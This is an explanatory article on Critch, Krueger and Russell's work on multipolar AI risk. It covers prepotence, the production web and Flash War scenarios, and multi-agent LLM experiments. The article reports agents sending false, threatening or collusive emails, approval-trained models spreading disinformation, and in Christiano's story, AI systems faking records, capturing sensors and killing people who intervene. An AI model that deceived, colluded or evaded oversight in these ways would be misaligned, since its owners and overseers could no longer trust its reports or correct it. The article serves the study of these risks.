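# Andrew Critch and Co-authors on Multipolar Failure, Externalities and Societal-Scale AI Risk

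## Many developers and many AI systems: the 2020 report

Much of the research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence concerns one powerful system that pursues something its makers did not want. Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, has written at length about a different danger, in which many people, companies and AI systems, each acting sensibly from its own point of view, together cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In that case, there might be no single misaligned system to repair or developer to hold responsible.

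Three works set out the idea. The earliest is *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Critch and David Krueger, who was then at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal. In 2021 Critch published an essay, "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes", to which the researcher Thomas Krendl Gilbert contributed ideas. In 2023 Critch and Stuart Russell published "TASRA", a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, co-wrote a standard AI textbook and founded CHAI to steer the field toward systems that provably benefit people.

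### Ten firms and a safety check

A world is multipolar when several powerful actors or AI systems coexist, and unipolar when one dominates. Multipolar worlds are prone to collective-action problems, in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. They are also prone to externalities, which are the costs or benefits of an action to people other than the one who chose it.

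An example invented for this report shows how the two differ. Ten firms each run a safety check before they release an AI product. A firm that drops its check saves 2 but costs all ten firms, including itself, 0.5 each. It therefore gains 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, whatever the other nine do. If all ten drop their checks, each saves 2 and bears ten costs of 0.5, which leaves it at 2 − 5 = −3. Every firm would be better off if all ten kept their checks, so each has a reason to sign an agreement to keep them. The agreement must be binding, because a firm would still gain 1.5 by breaking it.

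Now suppose that each dropped check does the firms no harm but makes outsiders lose 5. Each firm gains 2, so the ten firms together gain 20, while the outsiders lose 50. In this case, a pure externality, the firms have no wish to agree on anything because nothing has gone wrong for them. Any remedy must come from someone acting for the outsiders, such as a regulator or a court.

A reckless developer who caused human extinction would die too, but almost all of the harm would fall on other people. Critch emphasizes these externalities. When the Future of Life Institute (2020), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, interviewed him about the report, it titled one segment "Existential risk is most likely to obtain through externalities".

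*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) uses the remaining basic term, alignment, to mean getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. Intent alignment means that the system tries to do this, and impact alignment means that it succeeds. Either term means little unless the writer specifies whose wants count. In the ten-firm example, each firm's AI system could be perfectly aligned with that firm's management, and all ten checks could still disappear.

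### Prepotence and human fragility

Critch and Krueger wanted a name for AI powerful enough to threaten humanity that presupposed as little as possible about how it would work. They settled on "prepotent". An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- The transformation is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
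- No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. Merely changing the form of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

Critch and Krueger use "prepotence" rather than the more familiar "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. They accept that such an intellect could plausibly threaten human existence, but they think a much less capable system could too. A virus can destroy an animal without being more intelligent than it in any natural sense; it only has to get past the immune system. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable also assumes that it would behave roughly like a rational agent, and they prefer not to rely on that assumption. They list narrower abilities that might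 be enough: doing science and engineering better than all human experts combined, copying itself faster than civilization could respond, or persuading nations to cede control of their resources. CHAI's notice *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020) describes prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive sooner.

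They define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate. A whole economy of trading programs can therefore be one prepotent system, even if nobody designed it as one.

Misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, is prepotent AI that would bring about conditions humans cannot survive. This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "misaligned", since it excludes AI that would keep humanity alive in lasting misery. Critch and Krueger leave such futures out because people agree far more readily that extinction is bad than on what a good future looks like. A system can become MPAI after its release without changing, for example if a war uses up the resources people need to withstand the system's effects.

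Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent AI system deployed with no effort to make it safe would probably lead to a state of the Earth that humans cannot survive. They base this on the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. If a global change that nobody can stop continues for long enough, it could break one of the conditions for human life in many ways. Each particular way is unlikely, but the chance that at least one of them happens is much higher. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent system to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would most likely be deadly to people.

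An obvious objection to this comparison is that developers do not generate AI systems arbitrarily. They need oxygen themselves, they test their systems and discard the ones that behave badly, and they start from a planet that already suits humans. The share of all possible Earths that would kill people is therefore poor evidence about the Earth that a careful developer's system would produce.

Critch and Krueger concede much of this. They write that the danger depends on the distribution from which the technology comes, which depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. They say that how much effort would be enough is beyond the scope of their report. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" predicts catastrophic failures in complex, tightly coupled systems. They also cite contrasting studies of organizations, such as air traffic control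 and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, that have run hazardous operations with very few failures. The argument therefore establishes that we should expect the worst if people put no effort into safety, but it gives no probability of catastrophe for systems built with care.

Developers who want to survive may still take too little care. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system is useless to developers, so they have no reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system starts to do valuable things while still being untrustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge. Krueger's example is a system that would earn its maker a billion dollars and have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. But the maker's own risk of dying is one in a million, roughly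 the risk of driving a few hundred kilometres, so even someone who very much wants to live could accept it.

The complaint also applies only if someone deliberately builds the system. If a prepotent system arises from the combined work of people who never meant to build one, no one designs the whole system with their own survival in mind.

### From one user and one system to many

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI as delegation, and classify it by the number of humans and AI systems involved, naming the humans first. In single/single delegation, one human stakeholder hands tasks to one AI system. Single/multi delegation involves one stakeholder and several systems, multi/single involves several stakeholders who share one system, and multi/multi involves several of both. A company can count as a single stakeholder if it is united enough for the AI system to treat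 it as one person.

Most of the technical safety work they knew of in 2020 concerned single/single delegation. They expected that arrangement to break down soon after it began to work, by any of four routes:

- (a) Outsiders will want to own or share control of any system with so much influence.
- (b) The creators may fall out over how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question.
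- (c) The creators can make money by copying the system and selling the copies.
- (d) Other research groups, having seen what is possible, will want to reproduce it.

In the multiplicity thesis, routes a and b add stakeholders, and routes c and d add systems. The thesis is a claim about incentives, which a developer could in principle resist by keeping a system to itself. Critch allows for this in his post on research areas, where he expects powerful, alignable AI to spread widely but admits he may be wrong.

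On the optimistic view, good single/single tools would be enough in such a world, because people equipped with them would sort out the rest through ordinary politics. As evidence, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and the volunteer engineers who govern internet protocols by rough consensus. For the pessimistic view, they cite the First World War, in which generals had machine guns and mustard gas but no tactics suited to them, and the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. They also imagine that ten years from now half of all people could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but if polluting industries sped up the most, the environment could collapse before anyone adjusted.

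These precedents do not settle much, because the ozone case involved a small number of chemical producers who could find substitutes, and the flash crash was over within the day. Critch and Krueger take a precautionary view rather than making a forecast. They openly present it as a value judgement that it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how many researchers should leave single/single problems to do this work.

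They give one reason why the order of work matters. Knowledge about single/single delegation helps with the harder cases, but *deploying* a single/single breakthrough can do harm. When a company releases it to many customers, the release immediately creates a multi/multi situation, and nobody has designed the systems for how they will affect one another.

### When no single team is responsible

Critch and Krueger sort the ways MPAI could come into use by asking a series of questions about its developers and stopping at the first yes.

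| Question | Risk type |
|---|---|
| Did no single team bear primary responsibility for developing it? | 1a: uncoordinated development |
| Did the team fail to recognize that it was, or would become, prepotent? | 1b: unrecognized prepotence |
| Did the team fail to recognize that it was, or would become, misaligned? | 1c: unrecognized misalignment |
| Did the deployment happen without the team's permission, for instance through an accident or a theft? | 1d: involuntary deployment |
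| None of these: the team allowed it, out of indifference, malice or confusion | 1e: voluntary deployment |

Because the question about responsibility comes first, Type 1a includes every catastrophe with scattered authorship, however ignorant or reckless the individual contributors were.

In the report's example of Type 1a, Group A deploys a powerful AI system that manages an online service for developing machine learning. The system is not prepotent, because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Neither group tried to align the combination with human survival, since neither set out to build it. Some members of each group may have seen the danger, but each group had an incentive to carry on with its own product. Critch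 and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon for the sake of their own economies despite the combined effect. The world could similarly accumulate "AI pollution", meaning publicly available algorithms and hardware that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. Preventing it would require respected assessments of what people could build by combining what is already public.

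This example is only a moderately convincing illustration of shared blame. One identifiable system becomes prepotent, and Group A released it with the ability to absorb other people's algorithms, so an inquiry might well hold Group A alone responsible.

Type 2b, the economic displacement of humans, is a better case. It is one of the social conditions that make Types 1a to 1e more likely. It begins with people who set up autonomous corporations for respectable reasons, such as more transparent finance or more efficient supply chains. Other autonomous corporations move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the first ones with raw materials. If the corporations can eventually sustain and expand an economy without humans, people lose their leverage because they no longer have anything the corporations need to buy. The machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent, even though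 no person or company decided to deploy it. Critch's 2021 essay develops this scenario into the "production web".

The fragility argument is strongest here, because nobody designs an economy as a whole and so nobody checks whether its total emissions and resource use are compatible with human life. Critch and Krueger expect such an economy to be hazardous by default, unless the leading corporations coordinate to give humans something like welfare payments and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to what humans produce. But the economy would grow out of firms with human founders and customers, operating under human laws, so it would not be a random pick from all possible economies. The main dispute about Critch's later work is whether AI systems that served those people faithfully could ever drift into endangering human life.

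Type 2a, the unsafe development race, is closer to the first version of the ten-firm example. Two teams compete to build powerful AI. Even if both fully understand the alignment problem, each is tempted to move resources from safety to capabilities to avoid losing. A race makes all five Type 1 risks worse because hurried teams coordinate less, overlook more and secure their systems badly, and a losing military team might deploy something dangerous in desperation. The two remaining conditions are human enfeeblement (2c), in which people lose skills they have handed to machines, and the breakdown of honest discussion about the risk (2d).

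### What kind of research would help

The report describes 29 research directions, of which twelve concern single/single delegation, eight single/multi, five multi/single and four multi/multi. Although the report warns against concentrating on single/single work, that category has the most directions, probably because there was little existing research to build on in the others. The single/single directions include transparency, preference learning and reliable shutdown. The multi/multi directions are criteria for deciding which AI developers need outside oversight, AI systems that respect a social contract, protection against unsafe modification of AI systems, and "human-compatible equilibria".

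Critch and Krueger set out what shared oversight should achieve before they turn to systems with several stakeholders. If rivals can share control of one system, they have less reason to race. Joint control should also limit the risks each party takes for its own ends. Two groups with different political agendas might each accept some chance of extinction to advance their own. Both would suffer from a catastrophe, so if both help govern the system, each can argue for public safety. Critch and Krueger add that committees can also make it unclear who is responsible for dangers that concern everyone, and that cooperation between companies can turn into collusion.

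Human-compatible equilibria, the last of the 29 directions, addresses economic displacement directly. The report introduces it with the example of Alice, who runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire specialists in search rankings. She outsources the layout, then the headlines, and finally whole posts, until she has replaced herself as the blog's writer. The research question is which roles humans could hold without anyone having an incentive to replace them.

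To make this precise, Critch and Krueger borrow the concept of program equilibrium from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Two players each submit a computer program, and the programs interact and produce a payoff for each player. The pair is in program equilibrium if neither player, on seeing the other's program, would want to submit a different one. Unlike an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which concerns changes of strategy, a program equilibrium concerns replacing the whole agent. Critch and Krueger apply this to a human H, a program P that models how H makes decisions, and an AI system Q. The triple (H, P, Q) is a human-compatible equilibrium if P and Q are in program equilibrium and P's play against Q is an excellent predictor of H's, so the assurance it gives depends on how well P models H.

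A human might fail this test by being slower than software, by making worse decisions or, less obviously, by being harder to trust. Programs can read one another's source code, and Critch had shown in 2019 that programs able to prove theorems about each other can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. People cannot hand over their source code, so a machine economy that ran on such proofs could exclude them because nobody can prove that they are trustworthy. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that, as a side effect, the same mathematics might also help AI systems form stable arrangements with one another that exclude people.

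Later in 2020 Critch scored ten existing research areas on how much they help existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective. Accountability and interpretability in machine learning got 8 out of 10, and computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions, got 7. Preference learning and robustness to unfamiliar conditions got 1 each. He reasoned that companies already want AI that works reliably and understands its users, so progress in those two areas mostly brings powerful products to market sooner and leaves less time for treaties. He favoured research that shows a future demand on the industry is technically feasible, so that companies cannot dismiss it as impossible.

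In a comment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the reasoning, arguing that if developers trade reliability against other qualities such as speed, better robustness research leads to more reliable products. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in the decision to deploy that he treats it as roughly the only factor. In his view, companies wait until a system is reliable enough, and research lets them deploy it sooner. The low scores depend heavily on this premise, and neither Critch nor Christiano offered data on it.

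Four years later, Critch (2024) restated the position more bluntly in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*. He wrote that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. For example, an AI system that obeys its user will also obey a user who wants to build an unsafe one. He gave interpretability, which had shared the top score in 2020, as another example, because tools for understanding a model also help developers build the next one faster and may intensify a race. He had already written in 2020 that he might lose enthusiasm for the field if commercial and military aims took it over.

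## Harmful processes that do not depend on any one agent

In the 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tries to explain why events could keep moving toward a catastrophe that no single system or developer causes. Critch looks for the explanation in processes that run among many agents, whoever those agents are.

Critch's everyday example of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because the people in front, who pick the route, can change several times without changing where the group ends up. If you wanted one of the walkers not to eat there, it might be easier to talk the whole group into going somewhere else than to persuade that person to leave the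 group. Critch thinks some processes leading to human extinction may be similar. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the systems and companies operate.

A robust process probably has a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects departures from its course. In a market, competition can provide this feedback. Firms that produce slowly lose business to faster ones, so production speeds up regardless of which firms drop out. Critch advises against treating such a process as an agent. Competition has no goals, and people can predict its effects without imagining that it does.

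Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, calls a process "agent-agnostic" when roles, such as producer and consumer, explain its major decisions better than facts about particular firms do. To understand a failure, we would therefore ask whether the market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before asking what any one firm was like. Gilbert thinks multipolar failure is most likely to come about through some form of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. His wording implies that a process can be more or less agent-agnostic, since the agents who fill the roles can still make some difference.

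### The production web

Critch's main example develops the economic displacement scenario (Type 2b) of the 2020 report. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into management software, which analyzes a firm's cash flows and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry, replacing even some chief executives, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind their competitors.

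The most automated firms make deals and deliver goods fastest. They increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until together they form a "production web" that can operate with no input from anyone else. One of these firms develops software that does engineers' work. Within a few years, machines replace the human workers at most of the firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

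Human-run banks are now too slow, so the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Customers get so many cheap goods that it is almost impossible to prove harm in court. Even the firms' boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that the firms threaten human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to basic needs, to shut down. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

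Critch then retells the story with different agents carrying out the steps.

| | 1a: management first | 1b: engineering first | 1c: banks adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jobs to go | Managers | Engineers | Managers |
| Payments | Firms abandon banks for digital currencies | Same as 1a | Banks automate and keep up |
| Why regulation fails | Regulators lose the paper trail | Same as 1a | Countries compete to attract the firms |
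| Ending | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

The disaster still happens in version 1c, even though banks modernize and governments demand detailed reports, reforms that a reader of version 1a might have expected to prevent it. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or fall behind. The competitive pressure to produce stays the same in every version, and the firms escape control as long as human institutions eventually fall behind, no matter which one fails first or how.

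In a much faster version, 1d, a company releases free bargaining software. Within months, "decentralized autonomous organizations" (online businesses run by software) are trading with almost every major company and building free houses for the public. Early in the second year, they begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

### Flash War

Critch makes a similar comparison for war. Two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In version 1a, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically with all-out annihilation. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In version 1b, human officers watch each system's output, under public instructions to retaliate, also with all-out annihilation. One system malfunctions and misinforms its team of officers, and the resulting war again kills everyone.

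Both versions involve the same process, deterring major threats with major threats. Adding people changes nothing in the story because they do exactly what the machine would have done. Real officers do not always act as a machine would, so who fills a role can matter a great deal, even when the instructions are clear. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a computer warning of incoming American missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm.

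We could also call Flash War an accident, and more reliable sensors would make it less likely. But the malfunction is fatal only because both countries stand ready to annihilate each other, so Critch treats "accident" and "RAAP" as compatible labels that suggest different remedies. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had already used the term "structural risk" for danger that comes from the relationship between agents. In Flash War, that relationship is one of deep distrust with no way to de-escalate. Critch considers their view close to his own, but notes that they give little attention to the control loops that keep a dangerous structure in place. By that standard, Flash War is a weaker example than the production web, because Critch does not explain what would restore the standoff if one country stood down.

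### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch offers two explanations of the production web. In the agent-focused one, many agents together destroyed humanity, and each played a significant part although none was primarily responsible. The natural remedy is to give every agent strong preferences against marginalizing or killing people. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure produced processes that first excluded people from control and then drove them extinct. The natural remedy is to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and give the competitors more cooperative ways to deal with one another.

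Critch compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body, and calls both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary". He acknowledges that more work is needed to determine how much pressure is tolerable. He also thinks some RAAPs are good. For example, he endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition to supply AI regulation. Such competition could keep pace with the technology whichever regulators took part.

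### Does the outcome survive a change of agents?

The three stories end the same way, but one author chose all three endings, so they do not show that the process is robust. One reader asked Critch for a study of a single RAAP, covering its causes and the empirical evidence that it exists. A later reviewer of the essay doubted the assumption behind nearly all its scenarios, that much of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt, and the control loop weakens the more often either happens.

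Experiments with language-model agents can test on a small scale whether a process is agent-agnostic. If it is, replacing the agents while keeping the rules should leave the outcome much the same. Changing the rules for the same agents should alter the outcome if the structure drives the process.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts that win over an audience. For each topic, a model wrote two competing messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the winning messages, then used GPT-4o to check its output for harmful content. They measured five kinds of harm in each model, and nine of the ten measures got worse, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. With the more elaborate of two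 training methods, Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate of misleading sales pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, and its rate of social media disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

Nine of the ten cases match what the concept predicts, but the experiment used only two models, and in the tenth case switching from one to the other reversed the result. The competing messages also came from the same model. A monopolist improving its advertising would train on the same kind of signal, so the experiment is better evidence about the pursuit of approval than about rivalry between firms.

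Shared-resource problems are closer to Critch's stories. In GovSim, a simulation introduced by Piatti and colleagues in 2024, five agents fish the same lake. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to a limit of 100 tons, and the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues ran the simulation with groups of identical agents. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fishery for the full 12 months, while nine other models caused it to collapse within about two.

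This result counts against agent-agnosticism, because the outcome depended on the model even though the rules were identical. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, a 2026 paper on power in groups of AI agents, attributes most GovSim failures to an inability to reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. Adding one sentence that told the agents how much fishing would shrink the stock extended GPT-4o-mini's survival from one month to twelve. These agents did not understand how their fishing would affect the stock, and more capable models might not make the same mistake.

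The mixed groups behaved more like the walkers. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut back after the others objected, and the lake survived all 12 months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived in only one run in three, and with three it collapsed at once. A group can therefore correct members that overfish if there are few enough of them. The outcome also depended on which model the other agents used, since a group of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

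Agents that understand a shared problem do not always solve it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a successor to GovSim, five agents can write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. They propose measures that could rescue the fishery, including some that would expel a member, but vote these measures down.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for the concept. Four copies of one model play electricity users who share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. The researchers instruct each copy to maintain its own supply and warn it that heavy use can reduce capacity for everyone. The copies cannot communicate. They need 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve, which refills fastest when it is half full. The main comparison changes only the refill rate.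 The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level. A value of 0 means the reserve never ended a round less than half full.

| Model | Need is 0.8 times the peak refill | Equal to it | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

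Both predictions held here. All three models preserved the reserve until need exceeded the peak refill rate, then depleted it. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs effectively emptied it.

Scarcity and self-interest do not fully explain the collapse. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested users who gave enough weight to later rounds would have preserved the reserve. The three models failed because they acted as if impatient. Allowing more reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not help the other two, so the failure depended partly on the agents. The researchers did not test groups that mixed different models.

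A larger study did mix them. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed a simulation in which AI agents, typically four at a time, run rival vending-machine businesses for a year. Across 13 models and 20 runs, 12.6% of the 2,583 emails between agents contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude. Such emails appeared in every run, and every model sent at least one in at least half of the runs it took part in. But the rate ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, so the choice of agent had a large effect on the amount of misconduct.

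Li and colleagues also found a possible control loop. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a counterparty had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. However, misconduct declined over the year, when a strong loop should have made it increase. It is also unclear how much of the misconduct was caused by competition, because the comparison with businesses that had no AI rivals covered profits but not emails.

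Other experiments test the effect of changing the rules. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had two AI sellers offer the same product. When the sellers saw the full history of both sides' prices and set a new price every period, they kept prices well above cost. When they saw summaries of past results and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods, prices fell close to cost. In further tests in a market with differentiated products, hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history had the largest effects. A regulator could thus change the outcome by restricting what the sellers see, without modifying the underlying model.

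Bichler and colleagues also found some support for the first step of the production web, in which firms that do not automate fall behind. Against four standard pricing algorithms, a language-model seller took 71% to 72% of the two firms' combined profit. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could learn from the rival's prices, so the pressure to adopt AI depends on which algorithms competitors already use.

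Changing the rules can fail when competition is fierce. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compares a simulated market with only seller reputations to one that also has warrants, a form of guarantee. Warrants brought deception close to zero when sellers faced high platform fees or financial distress. During a price war, deception was about as common with warrants as without them. This counts against Critch's second remedy, because a price war is the kind of pressure that drives the production web.

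### From firms to culture and the state

None of these experiments includes the most important step in Critch's story, in which machines replace people across a whole economy. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues examine that step and extend the analysis to culture and the state. They use "alignment" for the degree to which any system, including a society's institutions, satisfies human preferences, and they ask why today's institutions are aligned at all.

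Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting, strikes and boycotts. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that institutions need people in order to function:

- **The economy** needs workers. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, which gives people money to spend, so firms make what people want.
- **Culture** has always needed people to spread it. Ideas that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with those communities.
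- **The state** needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate if it treats them badly enough.

If AI takes over these roles, all three supports weaken, even if no AI system seeks power. As in the production web, firms and states that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that do not.

In Critch's production web, firms stop serving people they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues explain why being needed protected people. They also give a reason to doubt that redistribution would solve the problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy what they need, but the government no longer depends on their taxes, and they now depend on its payments. Protecting people then falls to the state instead of the economy, and the state faces its own pressure to automate. Meanwhile, firms can use their new wealth to influence both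 the law and public opinion.

The evidence for the political part comes largely from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens' taxes, at least for some decades. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army, whereas the state Kulveit and colleagues describe would not need its citizens for this work.

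Kulveit and colleagues separate two outcomes that Critch's production web story does not distinguish. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks toward zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because machines outbid them for land and energy. A society could in principle stop at the first stage, and Critch's story gives no separate reason why it would go on to the second. Kulveit and colleagues give some reasons, the most concrete being competition for scarce resources.

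To detect the process early, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of widely consumed culture that humans create. Tracking these figures could eventually provide the empirical study that Critch's reader asked for. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this account and other gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled before machines could replace soldiers, officials or most workers, institutions would still need people, who would therefore keep their leverage.

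## Would well-aligned AI systems prevent these failures?

The main objection to Critch's 2021 essay appeared in its comments. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, argued that the production web is an ordinary alignment failure, because the management software and trading organizations in it do not serve the people who own and use them. Paul Christiano agreed and questioned the story almost line by line. The researcher Carl Shulman added that such scenarios are very hard to bring about unless AI systems badly fail the companies and governments they work for.

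Critch did not set out his argument as a list, but his replies rest on three premises:

1. Each AI system serves its owner well enough that the owner keeps using it.
2. Companies and countries that neglect human welfare outcompete those that protect it.
3. The competitors fail to agree to stop, although most of them would like to.

If all three hold, people could lose control of the economy and eventually die, even though no owner ever saw a good enough reason to switch a system off.

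### Aligned enough to keep using

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, each firm's objective is, loosely, "maximizing production" in its industry. Christiano asked why a firm aligned with its shareholders would want that. An aligned firm would also automate, trade quickly and produce efficiently, but it would pass the proceeds to its shareholders, who could spend them on what they need. The story does not explain why the shareholders stop benefiting.

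Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive. At first it meets the board regularly, and the directors' comments keep its decisions close to what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn the directors that its decisions will suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead because rival companies are doing the same, even though every board wishes the others would stop.

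Christiano considered this a central example of misalignment. The system keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting from what the board really wants, which is what he would expect if alignment research made no progress. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and won't return them unless you check every day.

Critch objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. A system can be more or less aligned with its board, and a small shortfall can add up. He pointed out that although 1 to the millionth power is 1, 0.9999 to the millionth power is nowhere near it (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). If each of a million decisions has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable, there is practically no chance that all of them are.

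This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If all the errors came from a single flaw with a 0.01% chance of existing, the chance of a perfect record would be 99.99%. If errors were independent but reviewers reversed all but one in ten thousand, that chance would be about 99%. A company can also survive many bad decisions. The danger therefore depends on whether anyone still checks the decisions, and Critch's boards have given up checking them.

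One commenter thought the dispute might depend on how hard the checks are. If a small team could do a check in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and competition causes most of the damage. If each check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

Neither case explains the end of the story, when food and oxygen are running out but the firms still secure everything their factories need. Christiano asked why aligned systems wouldn't work just as hard to secure oxygen. Critch replied that by then the systems have become much less aligned with human values, through many small steps that each board accepted. So he agrees with Christiano that the systems end up badly misaligned, but disagrees about the cause.

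*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) later gave the firms a different goal, a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status that each firm's software learned by imitating human business leaders. This partly answers Christiano's question about where the goal comes from, since real executives do pursue growth and status. It does not explain why the shareholders lose out. An executive who expands the firm at the owners' expense is already failing them, and software that copies the executive fails them in the same way.

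Critch and Russell also made the ending less certain. In their version, people have to decide when and how to shut down the production web. At best, they succeed but cause decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, they go to war with the companies or die before they can organize a defence.

Another commenter on the 2021 essay gave a better reason why shareholders might lose out. Companies generally try to raise their share price, which does not always benefit their shareholders. A firm can raise its share price by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, or by destroying a competitor in which the same person owns shares. An AI system that perfectly followed an instruction to raise the share price could therefore harm the company's owners. Making the system more obedient to management would not prevent this harm, because the system would already be doing what it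 was told.

In April 2021 Christiano published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, to show what he thought would be going wrong. AI systems run factories, investments and armies that are too complex for people to follow, so people judge them by results. One financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. People respond by penalizing any fraud they later discover and adding cameras and auditors. The systems learn to make sure nothing ever looks wrong. Eventually they take over the sensors and data centres, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

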